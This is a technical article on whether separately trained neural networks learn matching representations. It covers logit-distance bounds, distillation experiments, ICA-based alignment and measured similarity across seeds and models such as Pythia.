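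Real models presumably use some directions much more than others, which weakens the bound. If the variance in the weakest direction is a thousandth of the average, a guarantee of 0.99 requires the squared logit distance to be a thousand times smaller. A finer version in the paper's appendix implies, for example, that if the logits vary in at least ten directions with a variance of at least 100d², then at least ten of the canonical correlations are 0.995 or higher, regardless of the weak directions. For embeddings, this version uses correlations without subtracting the mean. It also holds for models with different numbers of dimensions, so it could apply to comparisons such as the one between the four sizes of GPT-2.

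Mean CCA has a weakness of its own, which is that it compares embeddings and unembeddings separately. It can be 1 for both even if the two models have different probabilities, because the map that converts the embeddings need not fit the map that converts the unembeddings. The researchers therefore defined a second measure, directly from the proof of the exact theorem. That proof computes the matrix between the two models from a reference label and D others. If the probabilities are equal, every choice of labels leads to the same matrix. If they are only close, different choices lead to different matrices, none of which fits exactly. The linear identifiability dissimilarity is the root mean square of the remaining error over all inputs and all choices of labels. It is zero exactly when the logit distance is zero, and otherwise

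dissimilarity ≤ √(2D/(K−1)) · d/σ,

where K is the number of labels. The number σ is the smallest singular value of any of the matrices of unembedding differences that these choices produce. A small σ is the nearly singular case from the exact theorem, in which a small error in the logits can correspond to a large error in the embedding.

For a language model, σ could be very small. The smallest singular value of a matrix can't exceed the length of any of its columns, and one possible column is the difference between the two closest unembeddings. With 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, the square root in the bound is about 0.18, so if those two unembeddings were 0.01 apart, the bound would be at least 17 times the logit distance. The dissimilarity is also an absolute length, so it changes if we rescale the embeddings and is hard to compare between models or datasets.

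### How small would the KL divergence have to be?

Training minimises the KL divergence from the true distribution, so these results help with ordinary runs only if a small KL divergence implies a small logit distance. The reverse always holds, because the squared logit distance is at least twice the KL divergence. To get the useful direction, the five researchers assume that both models give every label a probability of at least τ for every input, where τ is below 1/3. Then

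d² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) · KL.

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000 because the probabilities must add up to 1. With this value, (log τ)² is about 117 and the factor in front of the KL divergence is about 23 million. Holding the squared logit distance to 1 requires a KL divergence below about 4×10⁻⁸.

Even this figure is far too high, because τ can be 0.00002 only in a model that gives every token the same probability after every text. If the smallest probability a model ever gives a token is 10⁻¹², the limit on the KL divergence is about 3×10⁻¹⁶. A squared distance of 1 is arguably a strict target for a sum over 50,000 logits. If we let each logit be off by 0.1, the squared distance is 500 and both limits rise 500-fold, to about 2×10⁻⁵ and 2×10⁻¹³. Separately trained models still can't realistically meet the second limit.

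A better proof would not help much, because the factor 1/τ is unavoidable. Suppose one model gives a rare label a probability of 0.002, another gives it 0.001, and the only other label has the remaining probability. The log-probabilities of the rare label differ by 0.69, but the KL divergence is only 0.0004. If the rare label's probabilities are a thousand times smaller, their logs still differ by 0.69, but the KL divergence falls to about 4×10⁻⁷. The researchers show that the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, has the same problem.

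In principle, though, the inequality extends the exact theorem to nearly optimal models. Suppose that the model class contains the true distribution, that its probabilities and those of both runs are at least τ, and that each run's loss is within η of the minimum. Each run's excess loss is then its KL divergence from the truth. Since the logit distance obeys the triangle inequality, the two runs are at most 4|log τ|√(η/τ) apart. For fixed τ, this bound goes to zero as η does, and the embeddings approach an exact linear relation. A lower limit on the probabilities therefore excludes the pathological pairs of the first theorem, in which ρ grows without bound.

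Such a limit provably exists whenever the embeddings are bounded, which weight decay or a fixed training time would normally ensure. But the limit can be extremely small. If a model's logits range from −15 to 15, the least likely label can have a probability of about 10⁻¹³.

An embedding of 768 numbers is determined by 768 independent log-ratios between token probabilities. If only 20 tokens are plausible after a certain text, a small KL divergence between two models fixes the 19 independent log-ratios among those tokens quite accurately. It constrains the rest of the embedding much less, because the remaining directions affect only the probabilities of tokens to which both models give low probability.

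### Which linear features carry over?

An interpreter may not need the whole embedding to match, as long as a particular feature does. The logit distance gives a guarantee for single features as well. Suppose that a concept with several possible values, such as the language of a text, is linearly encoded in the first model. By this the researchers mean that a linear classifier on the embeddings, followed by a softmax, gives exactly the right probability for each value. They prove that some linear classifier on the second model's embeddings then recovers these probabilities with an average KL divergence of at most

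½ ‖A‖² d².

The matrix A expresses the classifier's weights as weighted sums of the first model's unembeddings, and ‖A‖ is its largest singular value. The proof uses the fact that a weighted sum of unembeddings, applied to an embedding, gives the same weighted sum of logits. So any linear classifier on the last layer is a linear function of the logits, and we can apply the same function to the second model's logits. The result differs from the original classifier's output only to the extent that the two models' logits differ.

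How well a feature transfers therefore depends on how strongly it affects the logits. Whether a text is in French changes the logits of thousands of tokens, so a classifier for French can probably use small weights, which makes ‖A‖ small. A feature that barely affects any token needs large weights, which amplify every disagreement between the models. In the four-label example, the weights for land versus water are proportional to 1/ρ and the logit distance is proportional to ρ, so the bound stays the same however small the KL divergence becomes. It has to stay the same because the feature is missing from the second run.

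### Experiments with teachers and students

The five researchers tested these ideas with distillation, in which one trains a student network to reproduce the predictions of a trained teacher. The usual method minimises the KL divergence between teacher and student. They compared it with two losses that use the logits, the mean squared difference (L2) and the mean absolute difference (L1), on three datasets:

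- The synthetic data consist of points in a plane, arranged in spirals and divided into seven classes. The embeddings have two dimensions.
- CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes. The embeddings have 50 dimensions.
- SUB has generated pictures of 33 bird species. Each picture also has one of 33 attributes, such as a particular crest colour. The embeddings have ten dimensions.

They trained five teachers per dataset and five students per teacher. The table gives the averages for the students.

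| Dataset | Student's loss | Label accuracy | Dissimilarity to teacher | Mean CCA with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | KL | 0.999 | 49.5 | 0.580 |
| Synthetic | L1 | 0.999 | 1.44 | 0.999 |
| Synthetic | L2 | 0.999 | 0.20 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 0.480 | 87.6 | 0.515 |
| CIFAR-100 | L1 | 0.492 | 4.56 | 0.767 |
| CIFAR-100 | L2 | 0.493 | 0.66 | 0.763 |
| SUB | KL | 0.93 | 3100 | 0.42 |
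| SUB | L1 | 0.92 | 10.0 | 0.99 |
| SUB | L2 | 0.92 | 1.6 | 0.99 |

The students have almost the same label accuracy, but their embeddings differ greatly. The researchers had trained the teachers so that a linear classifier could read the attribute in SUB from the embedding, and it did so with an accuracy of 0.92. Such classifiers reached 0.75 on the embeddings of the L1 students and 0.72 on those of the L2 students, but only 0.06 on those of the KL students, where chance is 0.03. The KL students classified the species slightly more accurately than their teachers, but their embeddings had lost almost everything else that the researchers could read from the teachers' embeddings.

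A further experiment, which varied the number of dimensions in the students, suggests why. Three dimensions were enough for a KL student to match the teacher's label accuracy, while L1 and L2 students needed at least six. Predicting the species therefore takes only about three dimensions, and KL training does little to make the student use the others as the teacher does. The logits of the wrong species presumably contain information about the attributes, and a logit loss trains the student to match those logits.

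However, the experiments don't isolate the effect that the theory predicts. On the synthetic data and on SUB, the L1 and L2 students also had lower KL divergence from their teachers than the KL students, which were trained to minimise it. This may explain some of the difference in their embeddings. A direct test would compare students with the same KL divergence from the teacher but different logit distances. The experiments do show that minimising KL divergence reproduced a teacher's embeddings poorly, and that matching logits worked much better.

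Matching logits isn't always desirable. The paper notes that a teacher's logits for very unlikely labels may be mostly noise, which the student would then copy. It doesn't test the method on language models, where nearly all labels are unlikely in any given context.

### Does training favour one arrangement?

The negative results all show that almost equally good models with dissimilar representations exist. Training might still avoid producing such pairs if gradient descent from a random start tends to arrange representations the same way every time. There is some evidence that it partly does.

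In the ten CIFAR-10 classifiers, automobiles were next to trucks in every run, and cats were next to dogs. Airplanes and birds were neighbours in five runs and had frogs between them in four, and the remaining run had a different order. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that some classes look so similar that separating them would hurt performance, while others can go in several equally good places. A photograph that could show either a cat or a dog needs an embedding between the two clusters, and on a circle that works only if no other cluster lies between them. Only classes that someone might confuse constrain the arrangement in this way, because their ambiguous inputs give more than one label a substantial probability.

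Network size also seems to affect how similar the representations are. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks to classify points in a plane by their angle, using 20 seeds for each of five widths from 16 to 256 units, and kept the networks with accuracy above 90%. Wider networks had a smaller log-likelihood variance distance between seeds, the distance varied less, and their embeddings were more alike. This agrees with the trend Roeder and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. But wider networks may also fit the data better, so their embeddings could be more alike because the networks are nearer to the optimum, not because they prefer some equally good solutions over others. The accuracy cut-off doesn't rule this out, since networks above it can still differ in loss.

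*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* lists further evidence from other groups. In 2025, Reizinger and colleagues observed linear similarity between models trained with cross-entropy, even though the KL bound gives no useful reason to expect it. Other studies found that the training objective strongly affects how consistent the similarity is across datasets, that models are more similar when their data and tasks overlap, and that early training may shape the structure they share. Most of this evidence is correlational and does not show which feature of training is responsible.

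Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), which the same paper cites, provide more direct evidence because they changed the training itself. They showed that requiring a network to be robust to noise in its parameters can force separate runs into closer alignment. So without that requirement, the loss must leave some of the choice between representations open.

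## Can the remaining rotation be removed so that single coordinates match?

The results so far match two runs at best up to a linear map or a rotation. As the example of French text showed, this isn't enough for someone who reads one coordinate at a time, such as by collecting the texts on which coordinate 12 is largest. In 768 dimensions, a typical rotation turns one coordinate of the first run into a weighted sum of all the coordinates of the second, with weights of around 0.036, so no single coordinate of the second run resembles the original.

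Nelson and colleagues propose removing this ambiguity after training, in two steps. Whitening reduces a linear map to a rotation or reflection. ICA then selects one rotation, which leaves only the order and signs of the coordinates undetermined.

### Whitening leaves only a rotation

Suppose that f(x) = A f′(x) for an invertible matrix A, and that both representations have mean zero. Their covariance matrices Σ and Σ′ then satisfy Σ = AΣ′Aᵀ. Whitening multiplies each representation by the inverse square root of its own covariance matrix, which gives w = Σ^(−1/2) f and w′ = Σ′^(−1/2) f′. Substituting,

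w = Σ^(−1/2) A Σ′^(1/2) w′ = U w′,

and U is a rotation or reflection, because

UUᵀ = Σ^(−1/2) A Σ′ Aᵀ Σ^(−1/2) = Σ^(−1/2) Σ Σ^(−1/2) = I.

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, describe whitening, which reduces the unknown matrix to a rotation, as solving half of the problem. A rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 free parameters, about half of the 589,824 free entries in a general 768×768 matrix.

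### A square has axes and a round cloud has none

In the linear autoencoder from earlier, whitening turned every run's latents into a rotated or reflected copy of (x₁/3, x₂/2). These two coordinates are independent, and each is spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, so the latents fill a square. The square is tilted by an unknown angle in each run, but we can see its sides, so we can turn it upright. The runs then agree up to the order and sign of the coordinates.

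ICA finds the sides of the square by searching for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian. One measure of non-Gaussianity is kurtosis, which for a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of y⁴ minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform variable. Along a direction at angle t to a side of the square, the kurtosis is −1.2(cos⁴t + sin⁴t), which is −1.2 along the sides and −0.6 along the diagonals. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian directions are the unmixed ones.

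If x₁ and x₂ had been Gaussian with the same variances, the whitened latents would have the same distribution after any rotation, so neither kurtosis nor any other statistic could single out a direction.

A short proof by Hyvärinen and colleagues shows why Gaussians are the only exception. If the coordinates are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of functions of one coordinate each, so its matrix of second derivatives is diagonal. If a rotated set of coordinates were independent too, the same matrix would be diagonal in both sets of axes. A symmetric matrix with distinct eigenvalues is diagonal in only one set of axes, up to order and sign, so the two sets must coincide. For a Gaussian, the diagonal entries are constant and equal, so the matrix is diagonal in every set of axes. The proof assumes smooth densities, so it doesn't cover the square, but the older theorems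 of Darmois and Skitovich do.

A single Gaussian coordinate doesn't prevent ICA from identifying the axes, because the other coordinates determine its direction. If 100 of 768 independent coordinates are Gaussian, ICA can identify the other 668, but the 100 can still be rotated among themselves. Forré (2026) proves in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* that the axes remain identifiable even with added Gaussian noise whose correlations are unknown, but only if no independent Gaussian part can be split off from any of the original coordinates.

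### How much independence is necessary?

Features in a trained network are unlikely to be fully independent. *Non-Independent Components Analysis* (2022) shows that weaker conditions can also determine the rotation, such as all cross-terms being zero in one higher-order analogue of the covariance matrix. Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, show that for sufficiently general distributions, it is enough that knowing one coordinate never changes the expected value of another. If this fails for even one pair, the axes are in general no longer identifiable from the statistics they consider.

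Under this weaker condition, non-Gaussian coordinates are no longer enough to remove the rotation. For points spread evenly over a disc, neither coordinate is Gaussian, and knowing a point's height doesn't change its expected horizontal position, which is always zero. But like a Gaussian cloud, the disc looks the same after any rotation, so the data can't show which axes are the original ones. One of the tests that Ribot and colleagues give is whether all the coordinates have different kurtosis, and the disc fails it because its two coordinates have the same kurtosis.

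Kurtosis-based ICA may not fix the rotation when features have a circular layout. For example, if a network places the seven days of the week at equal intervals around a circle, the kurtosis is the same in every direction of that plane. ICA would then pick an arbitrary orientation, so two runs could have the same circle but no matching coordinates.

### From one small error to another

The algebra above assumed an exact linear relation. Theorem 2 of Nelson and colleagues extends it to near matches. If a model is ε-nearly identifiable up to linear maps, then after whitening and ICA it is ε′-nearly identifiable up to signed permutations, with

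ε′ = Kε + K′ε².

The constants K and K′ don't depend on ε. For the last layer of a softmax model that satisfies the exact theorem, ε is zero, so ε′ is zero as well.

The proof follows the error through each step. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrices and R the length of the longest latent vector. Whitening turns an error of ε into an error of at most b = Cε, where

C = (1 + R²/λ)/√λ.

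(The published C also contains the largest and smallest singular values of A. For small ε these hardly matter, because A f′ is then almost the same as f.)

Next comes the rotation. ICA scores each coordinate with a contrast function J, such as the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine, and looks for the rotation with the highest total score, averaged over the data. At the best rotation the slope of this objective is zero. If every data vector moves by at most b, the slope there changes by at most (L₂(a + b) + √D L₁)b, where L₁ and L₂ are bounds on the first and second derivatives of J, and a is the length of the longest whitened vector. The optimum shifts until the slope is zero again. How far it shifts depends on the curvature of the objective, which the theorem assumes to be at least μ, so the shift is at most the change in slope divided by μ. A shift in the rotation moves a vector of length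 a by at most a times as much. Adding the original error b gives

ε′ ≤ b + ab(L₂(a + b) + √D L₁)/μ.

In the square example, the optimum moves further when the curvature is lower. With kurtosis as the measure, the total over two perpendicular directions is 0.6(3 + cos 4t). If a small change in the data tilts this curve by 0.1 per radian, the optimum moves by 0.6 degrees. If the coordinates had a tenth of the kurtosis, it would move by about 6 degrees. With a hundredth of the kurtosis, the tilt would be greater than the curve's steepest slope, and the optimum would disappear.

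Nearly Gaussian coordinates are therefore almost as troublesome as Gaussian ones. Sokol, Maathuis and Falkeborg (2014), in *Quantifying identifiability in independent component analysis*, study this case using sources that are Gaussian apart from a small contamination, which may shrink as the sample grows. The kurtosis of such a source is roughly proportional to the amount of contamination, so halving the contamination roughly halves the curvature and doubles the ICA part of K.

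### Are the constants right?

The published K leaves out a term. The lemma about ICA ends with the separate "+ b" in the bound above, but the proof of the theorem drops it when collecting the terms in ε. The term is needed because the whitened vectors would differ by up to b even if ICA found the same rotation in both runs. Restoring it adds C to K. The theorem still holds, because the limit on the curvature means the correction at most doubles K.

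Another error has larger consequences because the proof uses the latent diameter before whitening where the lemma requires a, the length of the longest whitened vector. Whitened vectors have a mean squared length of D, so the longest is at least √D whatever the original units were. If the original latent space is only 0.01 across, the published K is far too small. The correct bound on a is R/√λ, which makes K more sensitive to weak directions.

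With this correction, K can grow as fast as λ^(−5/2). If the weakest latent direction has a hundredth of the variance, K may be 100,000 times as large. Only part of that growth comes from the proof being loose, because whitening stretches the weakest direction until its variance is 1 and stretches any error along it by the same factor, here ten. Hyvärinen and Oja recommend discarding directions with very little variance before ICA. This is risky when runs match only up to linear maps, because a direction weak in one run can be strong in another, and the two runs could discard different information.

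For the uniform square with the log-cosh contrast, L₁ and L₂ are 1, a is 2.45 and μ is about 0.13. C is about 7, and the corrected K is about 530. An error of ε = 0.01 then gives a bound of 5.3 on the final error, which is more than the square's diameter of 4.9. To guarantee a final error below a tenth of the diameter, ε must be below about 0.0009. With 768 independent uniform coordinates, K is about 66 million. These are favourable cases, with equal variances and exact independence. As with Theorem 1, the result proves that the error goes to zero with ε, but its constants are too large to certify a match between real networks.

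### More than one good rotation

The perturbation argument shows that the second run has an optimum near the first run's, but not that ICA will find it. Nelson and colleagues address this by assuming that the optimum is unique up to order and sign. They state this assumption in their description of the ICA model but leave it out of the theorem's list of assumptions.

The assumption can fail even when ε is zero. Suppose the whitened latents fill a regular octagon instead of a square. A turn of 45 degrees leaves the octagon unchanged, so if one rotation is optimal, so is the rotation 45 degrees away. Two runs could end up with different ones, and the best signed permutation would then leave an error of more than three quarters of the radius. If the octagon is slightly irregular, the optimum will usually be unique, but only by a small margin, so a tiny difference between the runs can change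 which rotation is best. A stable match therefore requires a clear margin between the best rotation and the others, as uniqueness in each run isn't quite enough. Moving every vector by b changes the objective by at most √D L₁b, so a margin of more than twice that amount over all rotations outside the neighbourhood of the optimum would be enough.

The same gap exists in earlier work. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, analyse ICA on data that are a linear mixture of independent sources plus a small nonlinear disturbance of size η. They prove that a local optimum exists near each correct direction, and that these optima recover the sources with an average correlation of at least 1 minus a constant times η². They note that other optima may exist, and that ordinary linear ICA has this problem too. For kurtosis and exactly linear mixtures, they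 cite a proof that, under additional assumptions, the correct directions are the only local optima of the relevant kind.

Their theorem also requires the average of sJ′(s) − J″(s) to be nonzero for each source s, which is a stronger condition than being non-Gaussian. In the example of the square, this average is 0.13 and sets the curvature. If J is the fourth power, the average is four times the kurtosis, so a non-Gaussian source with zero kurtosis fails the condition.

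ICA programs usually start from a random rotation and climb to a local optimum, so the result can depend on ICA's own random seed. A researcher can check for competing optima by running ICA several times on one trained network with different seeds. If the coordinates change between runs, the researcher has little reason to expect them to match across networks.

### When no coordinates are independent

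Nelson and colleagues point out that the classical uniqueness theorem for ICA guarantees nothing if the data have no independent components. Theorem 2 avoids this problem because it requires only a well-defined optimum, not independence. Hyvärinen and Oja explain that when the ICA model doesn't hold, the same procedure is a form of projection pursuit, which looks for directions along which the data are conspicuously non-Gaussian. Two runs can agree on such directions even if the directions don't correspond to separate factors in the data.

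Suppose that a layer with two latents records only the language of a text, and that half of the texts are English, a quarter French and a quarter German. The latent space then consists of three points. No two coordinates of these points can be independent, because independent coordinates with two values each would need at least four points. Yet the kurtosis objective has a single best rotation, up to order and sign:

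| Language | Share of texts | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| French | 25% | −1 | 1.41 |
| German | 25% | −1 | −1.41 |

Every perfect run would agree on a coordinate for English versus the rest and another for French versus German. These coordinates follow from the proportions of the corpus, so they are not evidence that the network treats English as special. If half the texts were French, every run would instead agree on French versus the rest and English versus German. If all three languages were equally common, the points would form an equilateral triangle, the kurtosis would be the same in every direction, and there would be no preferred coordinates.

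## How closely do separately trained networks agree when measured?

The bounds proved so far are too loose to guarantee that two real networks match, so we have to measure the match directly. We usually feed the same inputs to both networks, record their vectors, and find the map, from a class chosen in advance, that brings one set of vectors closest to the other. The remaining distance is an estimate of how much the networks differ.

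An early study, *Convergent Learning* (2015), measured how well two separately trained networks align when the only change allowed is reordering one network's units. It paired units by their correlation. Nelson and colleagues fitted four kinds of map between pairs of trained models: signed permutations, rigid maps with a free overall scale, least-squares linear maps, and ICA on each model followed by a signed permutation.

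Each error in the table is the average distance remaining per input, divided by the latent diameter. The percentage after each ICA error is the share that ICA achieved of the improvement from permutation to rigid map.

| Pair of models | Permutation | Rigid | Linear | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (language model) | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 (25%) |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 (59%) |
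| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 (38%) |
| ResNet-18 (image classifier) | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 (40%) |

One of the masked-autoencoder pairs compares models of different sizes, which Definition 1 doesn't cover.

Each kind of map includes the one before, so the errors more or less have to fall from permutation to rigid to linear, as they do in every row. The ICA column is more informative. ICA makes single coordinates match better in all four pairs, so the axes it finds are not arbitrary. But the gain is small in the language model, where most of the mismatch between coordinates remains.

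### How good is an error of 0.131?

Pythia's linear error is about three times as large as the masked autoencoders' errors, although the softmax theorem implies that it would be zero after perfect training. Nelson and colleagues still describe the language models' linear alignment as excellent.

Whether 0.131 is small depends on the error a useless map would leave. A map that sends every input to the average vector leaves an error of r, the typical distance from that average, which may itself be a small fraction of the diameter. We can estimate r from the permutation column. If both runs have mean zero and the same scale, and the paired coordinates have an average correlation of c, the permutation error is about r√(2(1−c)). For Pythia, r is then 0.155 if c is 0, and 0.219 if c is 0.5, so the linear map leaves between 60% and 85% of the useless map's error. For the masked autoencoders, the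 same calculation gives 18% to 31%. This rough estimate suggests that the two Pythia runs are far from linearly equivalent.

There are several possible reasons. The theorem requires the networks to assign equal probabilities, but the Pythia seeds gave noticeably different answers to multiple-choice questions. Even with a small KL divergence, the embeddings could still differ in directions that affect only improbable tokens. The theorem also applies to the exact vector that enters the unembedding, after the final normalisation, while the measured vectors are described only as penultimate-layer hidden states. Finally, the masked autoencoders have an advantage in the comparison because their vectors are averaged over all the patches of an image, which cancels some of the differences between runs.

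The masked autoencoders also depart from Theorem 1's prediction that they match up to a rigid map, since a free linear map cuts the rigid map's error by more than half in both pairs. The runs must therefore stretch some directions by different amounts, which nearly isometric decoders would prevent. In Pythia, where the theory allows any linear map, the free map improves on the rigid one by only 13%.

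These figures are all averages rather than worst cases. They are also in-sample, with inputs from the models' own training data and no error reported for inputs left out of the fit. This understates the error most in the linear column. Pythia-160M has 768 coordinates, so with 7,680 inputs, least squares would explain about a tenth of the variance even if the other run were unrelated. With one pair of models per row, we can't tell how much the errors vary between pairs.

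### What similarity scores treat as the same

Many studies report a similarity score instead of a fitted map. Every such score is insensitive to some differences between representations, so choosing a score has much the same effect as choosing the group H.

Applying an invertible linear map to a representation doesn't change its mean CCA with another. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is stricter. For each run, we subtract the mean vector and compute the inner product of every pair of inputs, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two resulting lists of numbers. As *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) explains, CKA stays the same when a representation is rotated or uniformly rescaled, but it does change under a general linear map. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the share of each input's k nearest neighbours that the two runs have in common, so distortions that preserve those neighbours don't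 affect it.

CCA and CKA can rank the same pairs of representations in opposite orders. Suppose one run has two independent coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and a second run has the same coordinates, each rescaled to variance 1. The mean CCA is 1, but the CKA is only 0.71. If the second run instead keeps the first coordinate unchanged and replaces the second with an unrelated one with variance 1, the mean CCA falls to 0.5, while the CKA rises to 0.9999 because the first coordinate accounts for nearly all of the inner products. A feature that depends on the first run's low-variance coordinate carries over in the first case and is lost in the second, even though the CKA is higher in the second.

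The scores also differ in their chance values. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the average CKA after one model's inputs are randomly shuffled as the effective number of dimensions (the geometric mean of the two models' values) divided by the number of inputs minus one. For two unrelated representations of 1,024 inputs, the average CKA is 0.75 if each varies equally in 768 directions, but about 0.01 if the variance is concentrated in ten directions. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the chance value is k, the number of neighbours compared, divided by the number of inputs minus one, regardless of the representations.

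Untrained networks are another useful baseline, without which a CKA value is hard to interpret. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) reports a mean CKA of 0.899 between five seeds of a language model trained on simple stories, compared with 0.674 between two networks with random weights. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), the middle layers of two language models, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, had a CKA of about 0.8 before training and about 0.01 after it. Nearest-neighbour overlap, by contrast, was three to six times higher for the trained models.

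### Language models retrained from several seeds

Pythia has ten seeds per model size, which allows better tests than a single pair. Van der Wal and colleagues trained small classifiers on the models' representations for seven properties of text, including part of speech, sentiment and topic. For a given model size, the classifiers did about equally well on every seed. But each run had its own classifier, so the result shows that the same information is available in each run, not that it has the same form. It also doesn't show whether the runs agree on much beyond these seven properties. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, with sudden jumps in the loss and lower accuracy, so comparing only one pair could be misleading.

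McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, fitted maps directly between nine training runs of Pythia-70m with different random seeds. The maps align vectors from the residual stream, the running vector of 512 numbers that each layer reads and adds to. For each of eight pairs of runs, at each of seven positions in the network, McCann found the rotation or reflection R that best aligned the two runs, then tested whether R had any structure. The distance between R and the identity matrix (the root of the summed squared differences of their entries) averaged 31.99, compared with 32.00 for a random rotation. The eigenvalues of R were also indistinguishable from those of random rotations.

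A random reordering of the coordinates would also pass both of these tests, so they can't rule out that single coordinates match in a different order. A third measurement, the distance from R to the nearest permutation, does rule this out. The distance was 29.6, about the same as for a random rotation, so reordering the coordinates, with or without sign flips, would not make them match. A researcher who interprets coordinate 12 of the residual stream in one Pythia run therefore learns practically nothing about any single coordinate in another run.

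McCann also concludes that a rotation accounts for nearly all the difference between the runs, but the evidence for this is weaker. The main test used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. An autoencoder trained on one seed failed completely on most layers of another, but explained 85% to 99% of the variance after the activations were rotated by R. However, this figure measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the rotated activations, not how closely its output matches the first run's activations on the same input. In a smaller model, such an autoencoder also explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. Good reconstruction therefore shows little more than that the two sets of activations have a similar overall shape.

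A stricter test compares individual features on the same inputs. The average correlation between a feature's activity in one Pythia run and its activity in the other was below 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. The rotation recovers a substantial part of the shared structure but leaves a large part unexplained, which is consistent with the sizeable linear error for Pythia-160M.

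Other measurements are easy to mistake for evidence that runs learned the same features. *Logic Before Language* (2026) computed the CKA between every pair of layers within each network and found that three seeds gave almost the same pattern, with correlations above 0.99. This means the representation changes by similar amounts from layer to layer in each run, but the features themselves could still differ between runs.

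Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did the most extensive retraining in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, which covered 26 variants of a GPT-style model. They trained each variant with two, four or eight layers from 50 seeds, and each twelve-layer variant from five. They recorded how strongly each attention head connected each pair of positions in 100 prompts, then looked for the most similar head in the same layer of another run. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least reproducible, especially in deeper models.

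The 0.70 figure probably overstates the similarity, because it is the best of several candidates and because attention strengths are never negative, so even unrelated heads score above zero. Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream is much more stable than the heads, but they measured the heads by cosine similarity and the residual stream by CKA, and the two scales aren't comparable. The ranking of layers is more trustworthy because it is based on a single measure.

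### The effect of weight decay

Bali and colleagues also switched the optimiser from Adam to AdamW, which adds a form of weight decay. This made attention heads clearly more similar across seeds in the eight- and twelve-layer models, and hardly changed how well the models predicted text. It had no major effect on the similarity of the residual streams.

Shi and colleagues explain such an effect exactly for the linear autoencoder. Gradient descent with very small steps never changes the matrix WWᵀ − VᵀV, where W is the encoder and V the decoder. The random initial weights therefore set this matrix, which determines how much the trained encoder stretches each direction. As a result, two runs end with different distances between encoded inputs, and more data can't correct the difference. Weight decay removes it, as the theorem of Kunin and colleagues implies.

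The researchers set their tolerances before training such autoencoders. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs agreed on distances, nearest neighbours or CKA at any finite sample size, nor did any of 500 pairs in the infinite-data limit. With weight decay, agreement was reliable from 4,096 examples onwards. The same was true if the runs started from very small weights, or if the decoder had to be the transpose of the encoder.

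The researchers repeated the comparison with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-5m, a large set of small synthetic images, using a nine-dimensional layer before the output. With weight decay and 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs agreed on distances up to scale. Without weight decay, differences in stretching between runs increased the disagreement about distances, but all 96 pairs still agreed on nearest neighbours, contrary to the researchers' prediction. How reproducible a layer is therefore depends on the training method as well as the architecture and data.

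### Do different models converge?

The simplest comparison is between copies of one model trained separately. In 2024, Huh and colleagues made a much bolder claim with the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks differ in architecture, data and type of input. For their main evidence, they gave images to vision models and the captions to language models, and found that the two kinds of model shared more nearest neighbours as they became more capable.

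The theorems in the previous sections compare minimisers of the same loss on the same data, so they don't imply that separately trained networks will agree. The evidence for agreement also depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. Wider models have higher CKA by chance. Deeper models offer more pairs of layers to compare, and studies commonly report the best pair. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the highest chance score tends to be higher for the deeper models. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the inputs of one model many times, repeated the whole search for the best pair each time, and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones.

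After this correction, the rise in CKA with model size largely disappeared, but the nearest-neighbour overlap between vision and language models remained significant. The distances to those neighbours did not show the same agreement. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how close they are.

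Shi and colleagues dispute part of this. The correction depends on the layers with the highest chance scores, which need not be the layers where the models agree. In the LLaMA-1 family, the rank correlation between model size and CKA with vision models went from 0.68 before the correction to −0.85 after it. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its sign in all four families. But this held only with the original preprocessing, which clips extreme values. Without clipping, the middle-layer trends in one family reversed for both CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap. Whether representations converge as a whole therefore remains open, and even the better-supported trend in nearest-neighbour overlap depends on whether extreme values are clipped.

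*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) looked for agreement beyond the local scale by comparing minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs using the shortest possible total length of links. These trees mostly repeat the evidence from nearest neighbours, although two models that share many links seem to agree on the global arrangement of the inputs. Every such tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those shared by vision and language models.

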